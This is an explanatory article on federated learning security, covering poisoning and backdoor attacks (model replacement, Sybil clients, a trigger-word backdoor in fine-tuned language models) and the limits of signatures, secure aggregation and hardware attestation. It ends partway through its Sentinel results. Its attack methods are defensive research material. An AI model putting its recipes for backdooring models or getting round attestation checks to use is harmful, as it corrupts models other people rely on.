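# Attestation of client updates in federated learning: can signed contributions stop poisoning?

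## How does federated learning work, and where can it be corrupted?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model, called the update. A central party, the aggregator, combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends that out for more training. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, with mobile phones in mind. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has since used it to train next-word prediction on Android, Apple has used it for Siri and its keyboard, groups of hospitals have applied it to medical records, and groups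 of banks have applied it to financial data.

Federated learning appeals because of its privacy: the aggregator never sees the training data. But that also means it cannot check the data, and a client can send an update that damages the model or hides something in it. Clients cannot see what the aggregator does with their updates, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that some trust in the aggregator remains necessary. One proposed remedy is to attach evidence to each update, such as a digital signature, a hardware-signed report of the code that a machine has loaded, or a mathematical proof about the computation. How much poisoning such evidence can stop depends on where in the process the poisoning happens.

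### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, typically between 500 and 10,000 of them for a model trained on phones. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The aggregator selects some of the clients that are available.
2. It sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the weights), and a training program.
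3. Each client runs the program on its own data and arrives at its own version of the weights.
4. The clients return their updates, and the aggregator averages them.
5. The aggregator applies the average to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

The program in step 3 is usually stochastic gradient descent. The client takes a small batch $b$ of its examples, measures the model's error $\ell$ on them, works out the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and moves the weights a small step the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It does this for all its batches, perhaps several times over. If $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, and client $k$ ends with $w_{t+1}^k$, the federated averaging formula is

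$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, $n$ is the total for all clients in the round, and $\Delta_k$ is the client's update. A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. If each client takes a single step over all its data, $\Delta_k$ is its gradient times $-\eta$, and some systems send the gradient itself. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, letting clients take many steps before reporting cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters on slow phone connections.

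The formula doesn't limit how far one client can move the average. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and nine of them return a change of +0.02 for some model weight. If the tenth returns −1.00, the average is −0.082, and the weight moves in the opposite direction to the change the other nine computed. Clients also supply their own $n_k$. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the algorithm for Google's phone system in which each phone reports its weight in the average along with its update, so a corrupted phone can overstate that weight.

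The aggregator can't reject every unusual update, because honest updates also differ from one another. Clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution varies from client to client. Avent and colleagues give the example of kangaroos, which appear only in Australia or in zoos. An honest phone in Australia may therefore push an image model in a direction that few other phones do. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, treats this variation as a security problem in its own right, because an attacker can exploit skewed local updates to steer the global model.

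### Phones and institutions

How much anyone can prove about a client depends heavily on the kind of client. Avent and colleagues estimate that a fleet of phones may include as many as ten billion devices, and a typical round uses between 50 and 5,000 of them. The aggregator keeps no lasting identifier for any phone, and a given phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. A project among institutions usually has between two and a hundred clients. The aggregator can identify each one, and most take part in every round.

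Bonawitz and colleagues deliberately let people contribute from their phones without identifying themselves, which ruled out user accounts as a check. Their system relied instead on Android's remote attestation service, which verifies that a device and its app are genuine. They acknowledged that someone could still use many genuine phones to steer the model. This is close to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker takes part under many invented identities. Inventing identities is much harder when the participants are hospitals.

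Institutions also have more say over their hardware than phone projects, which have to use the phones people own. A hospital can buy servers with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to read or change. Intel's OpenFL framework, which Daly and colleagues cite as earlier work, runs clients' training inside TEEs.

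None of this makes the small group safer overall. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker with one client may be insignificant among millions of phones but could have an enormous effect among a dozen institutions. An attacker in the small group is also present in every round and can adjust the attack as training proceeds. The members may also be business competitors with reasons to send lower-quality updates than they could.

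### Points of corruption

Four kinds of attacker matter here: an outsider with no part in the training, a malicious client, an intruder who controls an honest client's device without the owner knowing what it sends, and an aggregator that is corrupt or has been compromised by an intruder. The table follows an update from raw data to global model.

| Point | What goes wrong | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
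| Sensor or labels | False readings, wrong labels | Outsider, malicious client, intruder on the device |
| Stored dataset | Added, altered or missing examples | Outsider who supplies data, malicious client, intruder on the device |
| Training program | Different code, settings or libraries | Malicious client, intruder on the device, aggregator, outsider who taints a library |
| Machine | Interference with the right program while it runs | Malicious client, intruder on the device |
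| Transmission | Altered, swapped or lost update | Outsider on the network |
| Aggregation | Omitted, invented or wrongly weighted updates | Aggregator, or an intruder there |
| Model sent back | A model other than the true result | Aggregator, an intruder there, or an outsider on the network |

An attacker can corrupt data at the sensor without access to the federated system. The attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) includes a case from industrial plants, where operators retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to overlook a real attack later. The simplest method in the taxonomy is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong labels.

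An outsider has more reach through the stored dataset, because many clients fill theirs from public sources. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, showed that this can do harm even when every participant is honest. In their simulation, ten clients and an aggregator all followed the protocol, but someone else had planted poisoned examples in the clients' training data. The clients fine-tuned two open language models of seven billion parameters to answer questions. With 10 percent of the training data poisoned, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer on 93 to nearly 100 percent of the inputs that contained the trigger, which in one variant was just the word "Firstly". Their accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. This is a laboratory result, with the poison spread evenly over similar clients,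 and the attack succeeded far less often when only a few clients held poisoned data.

The aggregator supplies the training program, but it runs on the client's machine, and anyone with full control of that machine can run a different program. NIST lists control of the source code as a separate attacker capability. That code includes third-party libraries, through which an outsider could compromise honest clients. Even the right program can be corrupted while it runs if the operating system can rewrite its memory.

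An outsider might replace an update as it travels over the network to the aggregator. Google's federated learning system for phones encrypts all its traffic, so this is probably the least promising point of attack on a well-run system.

A corrupt aggregator does not need poisoned updates, because it can ignore the updates clients send and write whatever model it wants. It also chooses the program and starting weights for the next round. Avent and colleagues say that an attacker who controls the aggregator can easily do any kind of damage to the model. They leave such attacks out of their review because the problem looks much the same in ordinary data-centre training.

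Designers can change where these points lie. In the production system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. The training runs in TEEs in the data centre, which can obtain decryption keys only for programs already listed in a public log. A corrupted phone can still upload false data, but it cannot forge an update or replace the training program. This design relies heavily on the TEEs. In 2019, Avent and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, had advised against sending raw examples to a TEE when gradients would do, because privacy would suffer much more if the hardware's protection failed.

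### Kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data and then running the prescribed training program on it. It can result from bad sensors, labels or datasets. Model poisoning means crafting or altering the update directly. An attacker can do this by replacing the training program, manipulating the machine or intercepting a message.

For an attacker with the same number of clients, model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because a client free to send anything could send the update that a poisoned dataset would produce. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly more powerful, though they knew of no formal proof. They also argued that data poisoning should be taken seriously because far more clients may be able to do it. A perfect proof that a client ran the right program would prevent model poisoning but still allow data poisoning,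 so its value is the difference in power between the two attacks.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general. According to NIST, such attacks usually need a large share of the clients, and they tend to show up in routine measurements because accuracy drops. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker might put a small mark on training pictures of green cars and label them "bird". The model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird and handles all other pictures normally. Because overall accuracy gives almost no indication of a backdoor, researchers measure its attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

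A harmful update can look normal. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that keeps each number in the update within a range that honest clients could plausibly produce, but still shifts the average.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and secure aggregation

Most of the evidence that a client can attach to an update comes from a few cryptographic tools.

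A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one digit of the file changes the hash completely, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. The hash of a model or program can therefore be used to identify it.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer holds, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to sign a message, or more often its hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes, but it doesn't show how the bytes were produced.

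A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A client can make one by hashing its dataset together with a long random number that it keeps secret. If it later discloses both, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the data have not changed. The random number prevents others from testing guesses about the data against the published hash. The check also passes if the client committed to false data in the first place.

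Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the aggregator only the sum of the updates. In outline, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks hide the individual updates and cancel out in the sum. The version that Bonawitz and colleagues used takes four exchanges of messages and still works if phones drop out partway through. The aggregator's computation grows with the square of the number of clients, which in practice limited a group to some hundreds of phones. Google's system therefore ran the protocol in separate groups and added up the group totals without secure aggregation.

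### Judging an update by its values

Unlike all of these, robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates, regardless of who sent them or how they were produced. The median is the simplest such rule. In the example of the ten clients, the median of nine values of +0.02 and one of −1.00 is +0.02, so the attacker has not changed the result. But the phone with the kangaroos may also lose its influence, because its update is unusual too. Most of these rules are also hard to combine with secure aggregation, because they need to compare individual updates and the aggregator sees only their sum.

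Who sent an update, how it was computed, and whether it is good for the model are three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The honest clients in the experiment of Zhao and colleagues could have signed every update and proved that they ran the prescribed program, and the model would still have acquired its backdoor. Conversely, an unsigned update from a stranger who ran some other program might improve the model.

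## What does a signature on an update prove?

If a client signs only its update, anyone who keeps a copy can resubmit it a week later, and the signature will still verify. In a sound scheme, the client signs the update together with a record of the circumstances in which it computed the update.

### A signing scheme

At the start of round $t$, the aggregator sends each client the global model $w_t$, the name of the training job, the round number and a challenge $c_k$, which is a random number that it uses only once. After training, client $k$ computes

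$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_k}\big(H(\Delta_k, n_k),\ \text{job},\ t,\ H(w_t),\ c_k\big),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $sk_k$ is the client's private key. The client sends $\sigma_k$ along with its update and its number of examples $n_k$. The aggregator recomputes both hashes, compares the other fields with its own records and checks the signature with the client's public key. If anything differs, it discards the update.

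| Signed field | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Hash of the update and $n_k$ | Someone alters the update, or its weight in the average, on the way to the aggregator |
| Job | Someone submits the update to another training job that uses the same kind of model |
| Round number | Someone replays the update in a later round |
| Hash of the received model | Someone mixes updates that clients computed from different global models |
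| Challenge | Someone resubmits the update after the aggregator has aborted a round and restarted it under the same number |

These fields protect an honest client's update from other people. But the client fills them in itself, so a dishonest client can put the correct model hash next to a made-up update.

Replaying an old update distorts training, because the update corrects errors that the model may no longer make. It can also expose a client's data. *EncCluster* (2024) describes a corrupt aggregator that targets one of three clients under secure aggregation. In one round, the aggregator learns the sum of all three updates. In the next, it reuses the other two clients' old updates, so the difference between the two sums is the change in the target's update. To prevent this, *EncCluster* clients encrypt each update under a label that contains the round number. *Chu-ko-nu* (2024), another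 secure aggregation protocol, includes a timestamp and the round number in the message a client uses to authenticate itself.

The signed hash of the received model guards against a corrupt aggregator. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that such an aggregator can send different models to different clients in the same round. It sends the true model to its target and sends everyone else a model built so that training produces an update of zero. The sum of the updates is then the target's update, however good the secure aggregation protocol is. Signed model hashes reveal this attack if the clients or an auditor compare them. *Flamingo* (2023) describes a way to avoid the comparison, in which clients derive their masks partly from the hash of the model, so that the masks cancel out only if everyone received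 the same model. The signed hash may also protect an honest client from blame if a doctored model caused it to return a strange update.

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) puts most of these fields into one public record. Its two aggregators both sign the record, which contains the round number, a hash of the global model and the submission period. Every client's submission refers to the hash of that record, and a public log accepts only one record per round.

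### Holding clients and aggregators to account

An aggregator that stores signed updates can go back to them if it discovers a backdoor months later. If it can trace the damage to one update, the client that signed that update can't easily deny sending it, except by arguing that someone stole its key. The aggregator can then exclude that key from later rounds.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, built such a system for ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model on real patient records to predict deaths in hospital. Each hospital records the hash of its update on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and then sends the update to the aggregator. In tests, the aggregator rejected all three updates that the researchers had swapped after recording the hash, and all three that they had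 attributed to another sender. Old credentials are public on the ledger, and anyone could otherwise reuse one to readmit a banned hospital, so the system accepts only credentials newer than the hospital's latest ban. Recording a hash took about 50 milliseconds on a local test ledger, or 1 percent of the time a hospital spent on training.

Signatures can also provide evidence against the aggregator. If it drops a client's update, though, the client's signature alone doesn't prove that the update arrived. The client needs a signed receipt or a public place to submit. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) uses a bulletin board whose entries nobody can change or delete. Clients post signed commitments to their updates before a deadline, after which the list of inputs is final. The aggregator must then publish a mathematical proof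 that its result takes account of every one. Anyone can detect an omitted client by comparing the proof with the board.

### Model replacement

None of this limits what a client may sign. Suppose a model has a single weight with the value 2.0, and ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Nine honest clients send +0.1. The tenth wants the weight to become 5.0, so the average change has to be 3.0 and the ten updates have to add up to 30. The honest clients contribute 0.9, and the attacker sends the remaining +29.1:

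$$2.0 + \frac{9 \times 0.1 + 29.1}{10} = 5.0 .$$

The attacker signs +29.1 with its own key, the right round number and the right challenge. All ten signatures verify.

Capping the size of updates would have helped much more. If the aggregator limits every update to at most 0.5, the average change is $(0.9 + 0.5)/10 = 0.14$, compared with 0.10 if all ten clients were honest. The attacker still shifts the average by 0.04 in that round and can try again in the next.

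Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced this attack under the name of model replacement. In the notation of federated averaging, an attacker $a$ who wants the next global model to be $X$ sends

$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{n_a}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n_a}\,\Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{n}{n_a}(X - w_t).$$

The attacker usually doesn't know the other clients' updates, but it can ignore them because they largely cancel out once the model has nearly converged. In the example, it would send +30, and the weight would end up at 5.09. The attacker also doesn't need to know the scaling factor $n/n_a$ in advance, because it can raise the factor from round to round and measure how well the attack works. It needs less scaling if it overstates its number of training examples.

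The target $X$ can be a model with a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 100 clients and on a word predictor with about 80,000, each representing one Reddit user. One backdoor made the classifier label unmodified pictures of green cars as birds. A single attacker, selected in a single round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent without reducing accuracy on the main task. The rate then fell gradually as honest clients kept training. An attacker who only poisoned its own data failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

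Attackers who controlled more clients could repeat the attack. On the image task, model replacement with 1 percent of the clients achieved as much as data poisoning with 20 percent. On the word task, eight clients were enough for an attack success rate of 50 percent. Data poisoning needed far more, although the researchers give two different figures, 400 clients in their introduction and 2.5 percent of all clients (which would be about 2,000) in their results. The main experiments in this 2018 work used plain averaging, so they are a good guide to what an attacker could do if signatures were the only defence.

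### Compromised devices and dishonest members

An attacker without a key of its own can use malware to control the training app on someone's phone and change the update just before the app signs it. The signature will still be valid. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents the malware from copying it, but the malware can still request a signature from the chip, unless the chip also checks which software is making the request.

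The attacker may be the rightful owner of a key. Tertulino and colleagues had the two largest of their ten hospitals train on their own records with the labels reversed, so that deaths counted as survivals. They measured the model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived; guessing scores 0.5. The AUC averaged about 0.87 without an attack and 0.41 with the two dishonest hospitals, although the three runs varied widely and one still reached 0.81. Every sender had a valid credential and every update matched its recorded hash. When the researchers combined the updates by taking their median instead of their average, the AUC stayed at 0.89.

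### Fake clients and enrolment

A key does not show that its holder is a distinct person or institution, because anyone can generate thousands of keys. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) gives an example with a model that reads handwritten digits. One honest client held correctly labeled images of the digit 1, while two Sybils, fake clients controlled by one attacker, held images of 1 labeled as 7. Since all clients counted equally, the Sybils together had twice as much influence as the honest client.

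Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, showed how little a fake client needs. Their attacker can simulate many Android phones on a single computer, has no training data and sees only the global models that the aggregator sends out. It picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random weights, and every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

with a large $\lambda$. This is the formula for model replacement, with a useless model as the target. In experiments with 1,000 genuine clients and plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. The researchers then had the aggregator discard the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. With 100 fake clients, the attack still cut accuracy by 32 percent on a dataset of shopping records.

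Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that this attack partly cancels itself out, because more than a third of the numbers in a fake update changed sign from one round to the next. In their own version, the attacker picks a random direction for each weight and pushes it that way throughout training. If the model stops moving in the chosen direction, the fake clients send smaller updates to avoid the aggregator's filters. Their version defeated eight defences, again without any real data.

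Researchers disagree about where fake clients are a realistic threat. Xie and colleagues cite Google's next-word prediction as a system that an attacker could join with simulated phones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) argue that Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri are adequately protected against large numbers of fake clients, and that an attacker there would have to compromise real devices, probably fewer than 1 percent of them. Their view seems more plausible for Google, because its system checks that each phone is genuine. They consider fake clients a greater danger where the training runs on less secure third-party software, or where the clients are social media accounts. An attacker could also combine the two methods by compromising a few real devices, training a generative model on their data and using its output to craft better updates for many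 fake clients.

The usual remedy is a public key infrastructure, in which an authority checks each applicant's identity and certifies its key. In the system of Tertulino and colleagues, a hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an authority such as a licensing board, which issues a credential with an expiry date. With plain averaging and no credentials, five Sybils among ten hospitals reduced the AUC to 0.57. Once the system required credentials, it rejected every submission from up to 15 Sybils. The AUC stayed at 0.87, as expected, since updates without a credential never reach the average. The protection depends on the authority, which an attacker now has to deceive or corrupt.

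Phones are harder to enrol, because a check on each owner's identity would end the anonymity that Google wanted to preserve. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention the weaker measure of limiting how many new clients can join each round. This slows down honest newcomers as well as an attacker with many identities.

### Signing without giving a name

An ordinary signature reveals which client took part in which round, which can be sensitive. Group signatures avoid this. A manager issues signing keys to the members of a group, and anyone who checks a signature learns only that some member made it. But one member could then submit fifty updates in a round unnoticed. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore suggest group signatures with limited linkability, which let a verifier recognise two signatures by the same member within a round but not across rounds. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026), a system that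 trains object detection for road traffic, uses such signatures so that roadside units can limit each client to one update per round.

Mishra and colleagues get the same effect from an anonymous credential, and their method shows how limited linkability works. Each client has a secret number $u$ that stays the same. In round $t$, everyone hashes the public record of the round to obtain a common value $g_t$, and the client attaches

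$$N_t = g_t^{\,u}$$

to its submission, with a proof that $u$ belongs to a valid credential. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out $u$ from $N_t$. If the client submits twice in one round, the same $N_t$ appears twice, and the aggregators exclude both submissions. In the next round $g_t$ is different, so $N_t$ is too, and outsiders can't connect the two.

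After a client makes a duplicate submission, a committee can recover a lasting pseudonym for it and count its repeated offences without learning its identity. Once the count reaches a set number, a second committee can help uncover the registered identity. Preparing a submission takes about 2 milliseconds and checking one takes about 3, on top of the ordinary processing of the update. But the method counts credentials, and Mishra and colleagues offer no protection against someone who registers under several identities or borrows another member's credential.

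### Signing an update that the aggregator cannot see

Under secure aggregation, the aggregator never sees a plain update, so it can't check a signature on one. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, used signatures to protect clients' privacy instead. Clients sign the public keys from which they derive their masks, and later sign the list of clients whose masked updates have arrived. Without the first signature, a corrupt aggregator could surround one real client with invented ones and subtract their updates from the sum to recover the real client's update. Without the second, it could tell some clients that a participant had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and so learn enough to remove that participant's masks. The signatures do not cover the masked updates, which travel over an authenticated channel.

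Other protocols have clients sign data that commits them to a hidden update. In *RFLPA* (2024), a client splits its gradient into encrypted shares for the other clients and signs each share together with a commitment. VeilFL splits an update into two shares that look random, one for each aggregator. The attacker's +29.1 might become +412.6 and −383.5. Each aggregator adds up the shares it receives, and only the two totals together give the sum of the updates. The client's credential proof covers the hashes of both shares, so nobody can replace either share later.

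That proof would be just as valid for +29.1 as for +0.1, and neither aggregator can see which it is. VeilFL therefore also checks that the hidden update does not exceed a fixed length. Outsiders can't repeat this check without the secret shares, so when an update fails, the two aggregators sign a statement saying so. The case against the client then depends on both aggregators being honest. In a system without a length check, a backdoor discovered later could be traced only through the signed commitments. Clients would have to open them, giving up the privacy that secure aggregation was meant to provide.

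## Can a client prove that it ran the right training program?

A signature links an update to a key. Remote attestation tries to link it to a program as well. The client's hardware signs a report of the code the machine has loaded, and a verifier, usually the aggregator, compares the report with the code it expected.

Google's 2019 federated learning system for phones used attestation to admit only genuine phones and apps. Bonawitz and colleagues credited this check with "some protection" against poisoning through compromised phones, but not against an attacker who uses many genuine phones to steer the model.

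This limit comes from the system's design. The aggregator sent the training program to the phones as a plan, which contained the model's computations and the criteria for choosing examples. A general-purpose runtime on each phone then ran the plan on examples that an app had stored. Attestation could show that the phone and the app were genuine, but the labels typically came from what users had typed or clicked, and a genuine keyboard app will store whatever phrase a user types, even if it is false.

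### From hardware key to verdict

Attestation relies on a private key that the hardware keeps out of reach of ordinary software. A typical check has five steps:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it. The hashes combine into a single value, the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a new challenge.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the challenge.
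4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the manufacturer's root key. It also makes sure that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
5. It compares the challenge with the one it sent, and the measurement with a list of accepted values.

If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the pieces of software in the order in which they start, then

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}, H(s_i)), \qquad \rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{ak}(m, c, d).$$

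The last $m_i$ is the measurement $m$, $\rho$ is the signature on the report, $ak$ is the attestation key, $c$ is the challenge, and $d$ is an optional field that the running software can fill in. Each $m_i$ depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to any component changes $m$. If the training program is one of the measured components and a client rewrites one line so that the program multiplies its update by ten, the new measurement will not be on the list. The challenge prevents the client from reusing a report that it saved before the change.

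A hash doesn't show whether a program is good, so someone has to decide which hashes to accept. In Google's current system, which Daly and colleagues describe, the list of accepted values covers the firmware, the kernel with its start-up settings, the base operating system and the application. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated learning system for agriculture, compares the attestation report with the hash of an open-source program. Both systems attest machines in the cloud, but the check works the same way for a client's machine.

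A successful check supports a fairly narrow conclusion. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it gives the verifier evidence that someone launched the remote system with approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE, the manufacturer's attestation service and an up-to-date list of approved software, since an old list may still include a version with a known flaw.

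### What Android attests today

Bonawitz and colleagues cite the SafetyNet Attestation API documentation for the Android service they used. Google shut that service down in January 2025 and replaced it with a similar one, Play Integrity, according to its page *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*.

Play Integrity draws on a lower-level mechanism, key attestation, which app developers can also use directly. An app creates a key pair in the phone's secure hardware and obtains a chain of certificates for it. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* advises developers to check the chain on a separate server, because a compromised phone could fake the result. The server must confirm that the chain leads to Google's root key, because some older phones create the same kind of certificate in software and sign it with a key published in Android's source code, which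 anyone can use to forge one. An attacker can also append certificates to a genuine chain, so the server should rely only on the attestation data closest to the root.

Google (2022) introduced short-lived certificates that phones obtain over the network, in place of private keys installed at the factory. One purpose was to make it easier to restore trust in phones after a security flaw is discovered.

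Most app developers need not keep a list of measurements, because Play Integrity turns the evidence into a verdict. This is convenient on phones, whose software varies widely. In the 2019 system, some phones had a runtime many months older than the one the training plan was written for, and engineers had to produce several versions of the plan. An exact list would have needed an entry for every accepted combination of phone, operating system and runtime. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* sets out three levels, which have applied since May 2025:

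| Verdict | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device with key attestation, even if its owner has altered the operating system |
| Device | A locked bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and a certified system image |
| Strong | The requirements for "device", and security updates from the past year |

The service also reports whether it recognises the app. An aggregator could require the strong verdict, but it would lose honest clients with outdated phones. Google estimated that the update requirement alone would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5 percent. If the owners of those phones write differently from other people, the model will also learn less about how they write.

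No attestation verdict covers a training computation. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes verifying the code on clients' devices as "possible but difficult" and lists mutual attestation between clients and the aggregator as a goal for 2025 onwards. In Google's 2026 system, training has moved to the data centre, which attests itself to the phones, so a phone no longer has a training program to attest.

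### Training inside confidential virtual machines

Institutions can attest much more, because they choose their own hardware. A hospital can run its entire client in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold an operating system. The measurement can then include the training program. Intel's OpenFL used smaller TEEs for the same purpose. Its aggregator, which also runs in a TEE, can check which code ran in a client's TEE before it uses the client's update.

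Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), but most TEEs protect only the main processor (the CPU). Nvidia's H100 extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts traffic between the two. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) measured how much confidential virtual machines slow training in a federated system with four clients on Microsoft's cloud. On H100s, training speed fell by 1 percent for DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and by about 4 percent for GPT-2, which has 124 million. The largest drop was 7 percent, for a small image classifier on CPUs.

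Many GPUs in use have no such protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to use them for training with differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one example. A trusted program in a CPU's TEE holds the model and applies every change to it. The untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the trusted program recomputes a random sample of the results to check them.

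The value of sampling depends on how often an attacker has to cheat. If the trusted program rechecks each step with probability $p$, and the GPU falsifies $k$ steps without knowing which ones the program will recheck, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k .$$

With $p = 0.05$, the program catches an attacker who falsifies 60 steps about 95 percent of the time, but one who falsifies a single step only 5 percent of the time. Sampling therefore needs a cap on how much any one step can change the model. Without a cap, an attacker could use a single step to do what one client did with model replacement.

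### Between launch and update

The measurement happens before training, when the client has not yet computed the update and may not have loaded its dataset. A challenge does not change this, because a machine that started a month ago can sign today's challenge together with last month's measurement.

System designers often close part of the gap with a second key. When the program in the TEE starts, it creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the field $d$ of the report. It uses the private key to set up an encrypted connection to the aggregator. The aggregator then treats whatever arrives over the connection as coming from the attested program.

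That holds only while the keys stay inside the TEE. Guo and colleagues point out that a client who extracts the connection's key can run the correct program and still send any update it likes. In the earlier example of model replacement, the attacker could send its +29.1 over a connection that the aggregator had attested.

Even if the keys stay secret, the report contains nothing about the data. The program has the same measurement whether it trains on correct labels or reversed ones. It may also read settings after launch that the measurement doesn't cover, such as the number of passes over the data. An attacker who exploits a bug in the program can change its behaviour in memory without changing the files that the machine hashed at launch.

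One response is to add more evidence. *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin, 2025) gives each client a trust score that draws on hashes of its programs and dataset. The system uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements. When attackers flipped labels, accuracy fell by 5.33 percent, compared with up to 99.6 percent under other defences. But the system also switches between aggregation rules to suit the situation, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from attestation. A dataset hash can reveal that a client has changed its data, but not that the data were wrong from the start.

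Runtime attestation also covers what the code did. Sentinel does this by tracking which instructions the program executes, and ExclaveFL does it by recording each program's inputs and outputs.

### Sentinel

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which was designed for military clients, where an enemy might take over a device through a software flaw. The owner of the training job adds monitoring instructions to the training program, and a recorder inside the device's TEE keeps a log while the program runs.

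The first is the control flow, the path the program takes through its own code. A normal training step loads a batch of examples, computes predictions, measures the error, works out the gradient and calls the optimizer, which changes the weights. The log contains the jumps, calls and returns along the way.

The second is the use of critical variables. The dataset and settings such as the learning rate become read-only before training begins. Weights, gradients and the error have to change, but only in the prescribed way; for instance, only the optimizer may alter the weights.

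At the end of the round, the recorder signs

$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_k}\big(H(CF_k,\ CV_k,\ \Delta_k,\ c_k)\big),$$

where $CF_k$ is the control-flow log, $CV_k$ is the log of variables, $\Delta_k$ is the update, $c_k$ is the challenge for the round, and the key $sk_k$ belongs to the TEE. Because the signature covers the update, the aggregator has evidence about the run that produced it. The aggregator checks the signature and the challenge, compares the path with the expected one, and looks for forbidden changes to the variables. If it finds a violation, it leaves the update out of the average.

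The aggregator does not repeat any of the arithmetic. If malware writes +29.1 over an honest update, the tampering is detectable because something other than the optimizer changed the numbers. The aggregator must see each update to check the signature, so Sentinel would have to change to work with secure aggregation.

### How well did Sentinel work?

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients over 30 rounds on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In half of the settings, every client had images from all classes, and in the other half, each client had images from a random half of the classes, to imitate non-IID data.

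The attacks used two methods. One diverted the program to a malicious optimizer, and the other replaced the honest update with a hostile one without diverting the program. Each method had a backdoor version and an untargeted version.

With Sentinel, the attack success rate was 0 percent in all eight backdoor settings, compared with 8.4 to 70.5 percent under plain averaging. Several robust aggregation rules did worse than plain averaging, and Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours, let through nearly every backdoor.

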